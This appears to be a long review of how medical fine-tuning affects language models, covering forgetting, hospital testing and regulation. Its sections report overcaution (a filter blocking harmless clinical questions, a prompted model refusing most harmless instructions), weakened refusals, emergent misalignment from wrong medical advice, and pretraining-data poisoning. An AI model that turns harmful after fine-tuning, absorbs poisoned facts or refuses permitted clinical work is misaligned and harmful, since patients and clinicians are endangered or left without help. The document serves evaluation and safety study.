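A language model stores all its skills in the same weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights to reduce the error on medical examples, without measuring the effect on the model's other skills. Those skills can get worse as a result, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A short calculation shows when to expect it. Let g_med be the gradient of the medical error, which is the direction of weight change that raises that error fastest. Let g_other be the gradient for another skill, such as reading a long document. Each training step moves the weights a small distance η against g_med, which changes the error on the other skill by about

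change in other error ≈ −η (g_other · g_med)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and medical training improves the other skill too. If they conflict, the other skill gets slightly worse at each step, and thousands of steps add up. Now suppose a share ρ of the training examples practises the other skill:

change in other error ≈ −η [ ρ |g_other|² + (1 − ρ)(g_other · g_med) ]

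The first term always lowers the error, so even a modest share of general data reduces forgetting. The training data for both Meditron and Med42 included such data.

In *Fine-Tuning Medical Language Models for Enhanced Long-Contextual Understanding and Domain Expertise*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested for this loss in reading comprehension by giving models Chinese medical exam questions together with the text needed to answer them. Five general models scored between 38% and 76%, and six medical models scored between 5% and 35%. HuatuoGPT-II had the lowest score, 4.73%, although it does well on medical exams without the supplied text. Random guessing would score higher on single-answer questions, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required format.

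We can't tell from this comparison whether medical training caused the gap, because the team didn't test the medical models' own base models. In a better-controlled experiment, they fine-tuned a general model, Qwen1.5, at four sizes on different mixtures of general and medical questions. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 63.0% when 90% of the data was general and 59.7% when 90% was medical. The gap at the other sizes was three to five points. But the team didn't report a score for Qwen1.5 before fine-tuning, so even the best mixture may have lowered its score.

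Further training on general data improved four of the six medical models, HuatuoGPT-II by 13.5 points. PULSE barely changed, and DISC-MedLLM lost almost five points. HuatuoGPT-II still scored far below every general model in the study.

There is also limited evidence of forgetting from comparisons between fine-tuned models and their base models. MedGemma scored lower than Gemma on a general exam, and the 27B version of MedGemma answered fewer of the answerable questions about long patient histories than Gemma did.

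### Refusing dangerous requests

Developers train general chat models to refuse requests that could lead to harm. This behaviour is stored in the weights like any other skill, so later training can weaken it. *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, a 2024 analysis of medical language models, reported that they were less safe than general ones, and suggested that fine-tuning may undo a model's safety training or that the medical models may never have had any.

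MedSafetyBench, also from 2024, tests models with unsafe requests based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles. According to *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (2026), that work showed that fine-tuning on safety data can reduce harmful output.

A newer test, MedHarm, focuses on requests where a detailed medical answer could help someone cause physical harm. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 1,100 such requests to 15 models and used a language model to judge whether each reply contained anything unsafe.

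| Model | Further training | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 1.6% |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | general | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | medical | 4.8% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | medical | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | medical | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 20.7% |
| FuseChat-Qwen2.5-7B-SFT | general | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | medical | 22.6% |

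Despite the jump from 1.6% to 61.2%, the table as a whole doesn't show that medical data consistently makes models less safe. One medical version of Llama barely changed, and the medical Qwen did better than the Qwen with extra general training. How a model is trained seems to matter more than whether the training data is medical. The UltraMedical comparison measures damage only if its developers started from the instruction-tuned Llama, which had been through Meta's safety training. OpenBioLLM-8B gave unsafe replies to 61.8% of the requests, but Jeong and colleagues list its base as the plain Llama 3, which had no such training for fine-tuning to undo.

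Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, made the broadest matched comparison. They tested 72 models, including 14 medical models and their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. A language model then checked whether each response broke any of the medical association's principles.

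Seven of the 14 medical models broke the principles less often than their counterparts. The average difference was 3.4 points in the medical models' favour, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). MedGemma was less safe than Gemma at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

UltraMedical was consistently safer than its Llama counterparts on this robot-command test, which contradicts the MedHarm result. MedHarm tests something different, whether a model refuses in conversation. General Llama models did badly on the robot-command test. The Llama family's 17 models broke the principles in 81% of cases on average, which left little good behaviour for medical training to damage. Among open models, larger and newer ones were safer.

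### Why refusals weaken

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets and compared each model with the same model before fine-tuning. They usually used LoRA and only 1,600 examples, and repeated each run three times. They counted a run as weakening refusal if the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

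General instruction data caused most of the damage. Across seven of the models, Alpaca, a set of everyday requests and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, while MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, weakened it in none. This is possibly because instruction data trains a model to comply with any request, while exam questions train it to pick an option. If so, a medical dataset of patients' requests and compliant replies is riskier than one of exam questions.

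The team then examined what had changed inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal activations. They applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart the two groups' scores were:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

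At the last token of the request, the probe worked almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models (AUROC of at least 99.87%), including those that complied with most harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original d′, compared with 87% in the other models.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but recognizing a harmful request led less reliably to a refusal. This suggests that a repair doesn't need to teach the distinction again. The finding covers ordinary supervised fine-tuning and may not hold for other methods.

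*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA with standard LoRA substantially weakened its refusals. Cao and colleagues got a different result with the same base model and dataset, so the difference must come from details such as training length, answer format or the choice of test requests. *RefusalGuard* also describes a way to preserve the internal pattern behind refusals during training, which limited this weakening with a small drop in task performance.

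### Repairing safety behaviour

Some of the damage comes from the answers in the training data. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined HealthCareMagic-100k, a popular set of real patient questions with doctors' replies from an online consultation service. A language model rated only 28% of the replies as relatively safe for patients.

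The team had the same model rewrite 45,000 replies to remove the risks, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of them. They then fine-tuned two general models on a mixture of this safer material and unscreened replies, minimising

loss = ρ × (error on safer data) + (1 − ρ) × (error on unscreened data)

This is the same remedy as for forgetting, but with safe answers instead of general text. The table shows the share of safe replies on PatientSafetyBench, a test of risks to patients, and the score on HealthBench.

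| Share of safer data (ρ) | Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies | Llama-3.1-8B: HealthBench | Qwen3-8B: safe replies | Qwen3-8B: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 33.5 |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 21.3 | 78.5% | 34.2 |
| 1 | 74.7% | 19.8 | 86.3% | 33.0 |

Llama's safety nearly doubled while HealthBench scores hardly changed. HealthBench scores were highest when half the fine-tuning data was the safer kind, and about 1.3 points lower when all of it was. Shi and colleagues describe this as a drop that grows with safety, but it is small. A language model graded safety and agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample. Shi and colleagues compared only fine-tuned models with each other, so their results don't show whether the best mixture restored the safety of the original Llama and Qwen.

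Further training can also make a general model safer. In the example cases from *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025), four general models tended to accept the most dangerous health requests. After training on preferred and rejected answers, they mostly refused such requests.

Repairs that leave the weights alone were cruder. Li and colleagues tested separate filter models that screen each request. One of them, Llama-Guard, blocked 98.6% of the harmful requests but also 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. When it blocked a request, it offered the user almost no useful help, such as safe advice or a referral. Nakao and Takemoto prompted their 17 least safe models with an added reminder to behave responsibly, which lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, MedGemma-4B refused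 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

### Invented facts and misplaced confidence

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the material the model received. Medical fine-tuning could reduce hallucinations by adding knowledge. It could also increase them if nearly every training question has an answer, because the training data then contains few examples of objecting to a bad question.

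*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) is the usual source for the claim that medical models hallucinate more than general ones. It tested seven general and four medical models on seven tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The paper's test statistic (U = 27) implies that the general model had the higher share in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one.

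Those pairings compare models from very different generations. The medical group includes PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, which all descend from early Llama models, while the general group includes much newer and stronger models from OpenAI and Google. According to the abstract, safety comes from broad pretraining and reasoning, "not from narrow optimization". That may be right, but the comparison can't show that medical training made any model worse.

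The study's other results do suggest that faulty reasoning contributes to hallucinations. Asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons, and physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

A later review, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), gives the same two medians, so it isn't independent confirmation. It argues that the gap is specific to hallucination because the medical models did slightly better on general performance (88.7% against 85.2%), but that difference was not significant.

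Tests with images try to separate knowledge from gullibility. In *MedVH* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave eight models chest X-ray questions with something wrong in them. They swapped the X-ray for an unrelated image, removed the right answer from the options, or asked about a finding that wasn't there. A combined score balances accuracy on these trick questions (a) with accuracy on normal ones (b):

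score = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that scores 90% on normal questions and 10% on trick questions gets a combined score of 18%, rather than the 50% average. CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model, had the best medical knowledge but often got the trick questions wrong. GPT-4V, a general OpenAI model, did best on the trick questions but had less medical knowledge. LLaVA, another general model, did well when the right answer was missing because it tended to choose "none of the above" anyway, so some apparent caution was only a bias toward that option. The team found that better prompts, or pairing a general model with a specialist one, may reduce the problem.

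*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared medical and general models of similar size and found that the general models did better on every type of image. However, one of its two pairs compares MedGemma with Qwen3-VL, a newer model from another family, when the relevant comparison would be Gemma 3.

Direct comparisons of MedGemma with Gemma lean against the claim that medical fine-tuning causes hallucination. MedGemma made fewer unsupported statements on the ClinMM-Bench diagnostic cases at both sizes, and at 27B it more often declined unanswerable questions about patient histories. Support for the claim comes mostly from unmatched comparisons, and there are too few better-matched ones to settle the question.

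### Training on wrong medical advice

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one field can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found this effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong health advice did about as much damage as wrong advice in the other fields. Subtle mistakes did slightly more damage than obvious ones, so a data check that catches only glaring errors isn't enough.

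Here the comparison with the base model is sound, and there is a second control. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets don't cause comparable misalignment, so the content of the answers is responsible, not fine-tuning itself. One possible explanation is that a model can fit the bad answers either by learning to be wrong about medicine or by taking on a generally harmful character, and training may favour the second.

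Studies disagree on how often this happens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found it in all four of its test models after training on bad medical advice and on two other harmful datasets. Models whose pretraining text contained more examples of well-behaved AI were safer before this training, but no better protected against its effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and only in families with more than 200 billion parameters. The studies used different data and measures, so the second result doesn't establish that a hospital can safely fine-tune a small model.

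Misalignment from fine-tuning looks preventable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Adding ordinary data may also help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes two small models trained on half bad medical advice and half general conversation, both of which showed negligible misalignment on other subjects. However, adding ordinary data doesn't make the medical advice correct.

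### Misinformation in the training text

Web corpora already contain plenty of false medical claims, as Jia and colleagues' estimates for fluoride and vaccines suggest. Someone could also add them deliberately, which researchers call data poisoning. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a model's pretraining data with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the clean version.

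The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on exam scores would have missed the problem. Medical fine-tuning didn't cause the errors, but a medical model can inherit them from its base model or take in new ones from the text its developers add. As a partial remedy, the team checked the models' output against a database of established medical relationships, which caught about 92% of the harmful content without retraining.

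## Testing a medical model before clinical use

A hospital can't choose which model to install from published scores, because they vary with the prompt, the raters, the base model and the records. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician quoted by Spichak, said that nobody has a framework for continually evaluating medical models against general ones and each other. A hospital can build a small framework of its own.

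### Four arms

The test runs the same cases through four arms, or ways of doing the task:

- current practice, meaning what clinicians do now with their usual resources
- the plain base model, with a short prompt
- the base model with a carefully chosen prompt and retrieval from the hospital's own guidelines
- the medical model, with its own carefully chosen prompt and the same retrieval

Suppose a model must decide which of 500 patient messages need a same-day reply, and a panel of clinicians has agreed on the right answers. Current practice gets 84% right, the plain base model 80%, the base model with a prompt and retrieval 89%, and the medical model 90%. These numbers are invented to illustrate what each comparison measures.

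| Contrast | Difference in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with prompt and retrieval, minus plain base model | +9 | What the hospital can gain without any training |
| Medical model, minus base model with prompt and retrieval | +1 | What medical training adds to that |
| Medical model, minus plain base model | +10 | Prompt, retrieval and training combined |
| Medical model, minus current practice | +6 | Whether the model does the task better than the hospital does now |

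Only one point of the ten-point gain comes from medical training, although a supplier could truthfully advertise all ten. The hospital might do nearly as well with the base model, which may be cheaper and easier to replace.

Running the medical model once with the plain prompt is also useful and takes only computing time. If it beats the base model with that prompt but not when both models use retrieval, its medical training mostly supplied facts that the retrieved documents also contain, as happened with MedGemma and Gemma on the conclusions of meta-analyses.

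Suppliers of commercial tools often don't name their base model. The hospital then has to compare the tool with the best general model its privacy rules allow. This comparison shows which product is better for the task, but not the effect of medical training.

### Choosing the cases

The hospital should test the models on its own cases, dated after the models' training data ends, because a model can do worse on later notes, as NYUTron did. If a supplier trained a model on the hospital's records, the test should also leave out every patient in that training set, because notes about the same patient repeat each other.

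*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) lists task types that clinicians have checked, in five categories including decision support, note writing and communication with patients. A hospital can use the list to find tasks missing from its own tests. A model that summarises notes well may still answer patients poorly, so each intended use needs its own test cases.

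Questions that clinicians have typed into an existing tool are easy to collect but may favour that tool. This may be one reason the two OpenEvidence studies disagreed. Sampling questions from several sources, such as search logs, messages to specialists and ward rounds, reduces that bias.

The hospital should choose prompts on a separate set of cases and try the same number of prompts for each model, because a prompt chosen to suit one model can create an apparent gain, as Jeong and colleagues found. It should also write down beforehand which score it will base its choice on and how large a gain would justify the cost of the medical model.

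Clinicians need to rate open-ended answers without knowing which arm produced each one. They often disagree about single answers, so each answer needs at least two raters. With two raters, 500 cases in four arms require 4,000 ratings. Physicians in Feng and colleagues' study spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison. At that rate, the ratings would take about 140 hours. A smaller hospital could rate 150 cases by hand and use tasks with known answers for the rest.

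Because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the test should include some dangerous requests and some questions with a false premise, scored separately from accuracy.

### How many cases are enough

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model answers 90% of 500 test questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 500), or 2.6 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87.4% to 92.6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If only 50 of the 500 questions are about children, the margin for that subgroup at the same accuracy is more than eight points, which is too wide to show that the model is safe for them.

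Comparing two models on the same questions is more efficient, because only the questions where they disagree matter. In the example, the medical model got 450 messages right and the helped base model 445. Say the medical model alone was right on 23 and the base model alone on 18. The margin on the one-point difference is then

1.96 × √(23 + 18 − 5²/500) / 500 ≈ 2.5 points

so the hospital could not tell the two apart. To detect a true two-point difference four times out of five, when the models disagree on 8% of cases, it would need about 1,560 cases.

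Detecting rare harms takes far more test cases. If a model gives a harmful answer at rate r, the chance of seeing none in 100 queries is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This chance is still 5% when r is 2.95%, so 100 queries without a harmful answer are compatible with a true rate near 3%. At 1,000 queries a day, that would be about 30 harmful answers daily. After n queries with no harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is approximately 3 / n, so 500 such queries rule out rates above roughly 0.6%, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%.

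Rates near 3% are realistic, since the best clinical tool in the NOHARM study had a severe-harm rate of about that size.

An average can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the true emergencies. If emergencies make up 2% of a hospital's messages, a random sample of 500 messages contains about ten. The hospital should add more emergencies to the sample and report the results for them separately.

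The 960 answers in that test also carry less information than 960 different patients would. With m versions of each case and a correlation ρ between the answers to them, the effective number is

effective n = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 960 answers provide about as much information as 113 independent ones. The same correction applies when a hospital asks each question several times or takes many notes from a few patients.

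### Stress tests

Models that score well on standard benchmark questions can still be unreliable. A *Nature Medicine* study from June 2026 altered medical benchmark questions, many of them with images, and gave them to frontier models including GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leading models could still guess the right answer after the researchers removed key information they should have needed. Very small changes to the prompt could also make the models switch answers, and some of their explanations were convincing but wrong. Clinicians also helped assess the benchmarks, and the study found that popular ones differ widely in what they measure. Topol (2026) described the models as "not ready" when announcing the results.

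A model that answers correctly without the X-ray is using something else, perhaps a pattern in the options or a memorised case, which may be missing on the ward. The makers of these three models have since released newer ones, and failure rates may have changed a good deal. The procedure is more useful to a hospital than the scores because anyone can repeat it on a newer model.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports such an experiment on seven models, including GPT-5, the small Qwen3-8B and a version of Qwen compressed to save memory. Without added noise, the models recalled between 92.5% and 95.0% of the information in the cases, and five of the seven got 39 of 40 questions about clinical priorities right. With noise, their scores on an index of recall, relevance and brevity ranged from 0.64 to 4.98.

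The 7.8-fold range is a ratio on an index that the researchers designed and that partly rewards short answers, so it doesn't mean that one model is nearly eight times as dangerous as another. A near tie on the forty baseline questions was to be expected whatever the models' real differences, because so few questions can hardly separate good models.

A hospital can build its own stress test from 100 of its cases by making several versions of each:

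- one with a decisive fact missing, such as the potassium level, where a good answer asks for it
- one with irrelevant family history or a pasted-in old note
- one with typing errors and local abbreviations
- one with a single fact changed so that the right answer changes too, such as a new pregnancy

The medical model and the base model should both take the same test. Medical training could help a model read abbreviations but make it respond worse when facts are missing, since nearly every exam question has an answer.

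### When the supplier changes the base model

A new base model changes both the starting score and the effect of adaptation. The MeditronFO training data helped Apertus far more than Gemma, so a gain measured on one base doesn't carry over to another. The prompts the hospital chose may not suit the new base either.

A hospital's model can also change without anyone there requesting it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that generative tools may change over time through updates to the underlying model. The general models used for comparison change too, so a hospital that chose a medical model a year ago may find that a newer general model now performs better.

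A hospital can easily repeat the test when the model is updated if it has kept the cases, answers and prompts. It runs the old and new versions on the same cases and reviews those that only one version answered correctly. A small improvement in accuracy, such as from 450 to 455 correct answers, could mean that the new version corrected 25 errors but made 20 new ones, all involving drug doses.

Each rerun should include some new cases, because clinical practice changes and prompts tuned repeatedly against the same set will fit its quirks. It should cover the stress test and the dangerous requests as well as accuracy.

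A hospital can retest a model after a change only if it knows about the change. A contract can require the supplier to name the base model and its version, give notice before replacing it, and keep the old version running until the hospital has finished testing the new one. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers already controls when the model changes.

### Trials that measured care

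A test on stored records compares a model's answers with a clinician's, but it can't show what clinicians would do with the model's answers. An intermediate step is shadow deployment, in which the model runs on live cases but clinicians don't see its output. NYUTron ran in much this way for four months in the live record system. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists shadow deployment among the methods the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for generative AI, along with tests on real patient inputs, standardised patient interactions, expert review and prospective studies.

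The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes and warns them about possible mistakes. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a general model, according to Michigan Public (2026). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study from before the randomised trial, found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with the tool. It estimated that Penda could avoid diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. All the surveyed clinicians who used the tool said it improved their care.

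In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

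Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 tool patients, while another had 24 control patients and 329 tool patients. Randomising clinicians means that none of them has to switch between working with and without the tool, but it can leave such imbalances.

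The notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But clinicians knew the tool was reading their notes, which may have led them to write fuller ones. Antibiotic prescribing, hypertension care and patient satisfaction showed no clear difference.

The way clinicians responded to the tool's advice may also have reduced its benefit in the trial. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these visits and partly in 57.3%, and the experts judged the clinicians' decision to follow it or not unjustified in 71.6%. Replacing GPT-4o with a somewhat better medical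 model would do little for patients if clinicians kept responding to its advice the same way.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test generative AI on patient outcomes. The trial compared using the tool with not using it, so it can't show whether medical fine-tuning would have helped. No published trial appears to have randomised clinicians or patients between a fine-tuned medical model and its own base model.

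Sample size is one likely reason that no trial has directly tested the effect of medical training in live use. If 2.0% of patients have a treatment failure with the base model and the medical model would cut that to 1.8%, a trial needs about 73,000 patients in each group for the standard 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if it randomises clinicians instead of patients. A cheaper trial could give both groups a tool, hide which model is behind it, and compare the quality of treatment plans or the share of advice that clinicians follow. This would not prove that the medical model improves patients' health, but it would be the first direct evidence on medical training in live use.

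### What the FDA asks for

As of December 2026, no rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a developer to compare a medical model with its base model. The rules on naming the base model differ between the three, and in each they depend on whether the software counts as a medical device.

In the US, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026, sets out four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing it, and the professional must be able to check the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly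 counts as a device.

In its examples, the FDA treats some of the models discussed here differently from others. It doesn't intend to actively regulate software that uses a patient's characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant. But software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide an immediate response, is a device. Time pressure matters because a hurried clinician can't check the software's reasoning and may accept its prediction without question.

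In nonbinding guidance, the FDA recommends that suppliers of exempt software describe in plain language the intended patients, the method, the data and the results of validation studies. The data description should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their own patients. A supplier could follow this list without naming its base model or reporting that model's score. It would struggle to describe the data fully, though, because few companies publish the pretraining data for their general models.

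Device makers have to show the FDA that their product is safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that most AI devices have come through a route that compares them with a similar device already on the market. Of about 1,450 authorised AI devices, none appeared to use generative AI. RecovryAI's patient-facing generative application received a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale.

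The FDA also lets device makers get future changes approved in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a maker with an approved "predetermined change control plan" can make the updates covered by the plan without a new application each time. This suits planned retraining on new data, but works less well when another company replaces the base model, because the device maker may not know what will change or when.

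In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Under the approach it describes, the agency would evaluate the finished device as users will encounter it, not the base model by itself (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The evaluation would combine benchmarks with tests in clinical conditions, somewhat as a medical school examines and supervises its students.

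Testing the finished device is a sensible way to decide whether it is safe enough to sell, but a device can pass without anyone learning whether its medical training helped. A buyer choosing between the device and a general model would still need a comparison of the two.

The discussion paper does address the base model in other ways. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes questions about how device makers could use contracts or technical controls to detect updates to another company's model. It also describes a voluntary file that a base model's developer could use to give the FDA information, which device makers may then refer to. The file would go to the regulator, not to hospitals, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that submitting one would not authorise the model for any medical use.

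The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this. The agency's questions drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Developers have the base model and the training data, but only the hospital has its own later records, so neither can run the whole four-arm test alone.

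### European and British rules

In the EU, software that a company intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions is a medical device under a 2017 regulation. It usually needs approval from an independent body, based on clinical evidence and technical documents. The AI Act of 2024 treats a device that needs this approval as high-risk AI and adds duties on data, testing and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to start in August 2027 for medical devices, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them to as late as August 2028, so device law is the main source of requirements for now.

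Whoever fine-tunes a model may take on legal responsibility for it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company or hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one, puts its own name on one, or changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition depends on the system's purpose, so a hospital that uses an unmodified chat model for diagnosis could become the provider, while one that fine-tunes a model to sort its catering orders would not.

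Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Medical adaptation rarely comes close to that threshold. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, and one pass over MEDITRON's 48.1 billion medical tokens is about 2.4% of that. The developer of a medical version would normally be responsible for the medical product, while the base model's maker would keep the duties for the base model.

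EU device law also lets hospitals make and use their own devices without the usual approval, if they don't pass them on to other organisations and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own notes might use this exception. The four-arm test would help with the justification, especially if the medical product on sale were no better than its base model.

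The EU requires the most disclosure. Under the AI Act, the technical file for a high-risk system must describe any pretrained models from other companies and how the provider used or modified them. Regulators can see that file, but hospitals have no general right to it. Hospitals get instructions for use, which must cover accuracy and known limits but need not name the base model.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies regulations from 2002 that weren't written for language models. Software for diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device, but much of it falls into the lowest class, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect and report data on devices in use. Those duties would help catch failures after an update, but they don't require the manufacturer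 to name the base model or compare the product with it.

The MHRA has run a test programme for AI devices called the AI Airlock, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. It has published principles with the FDA and Canada's regulator on planned changes to AI devices and on openness about how they work. Those principles are voluntary, and a British hospital that wants to know which base model a product uses has to ask the supplier.
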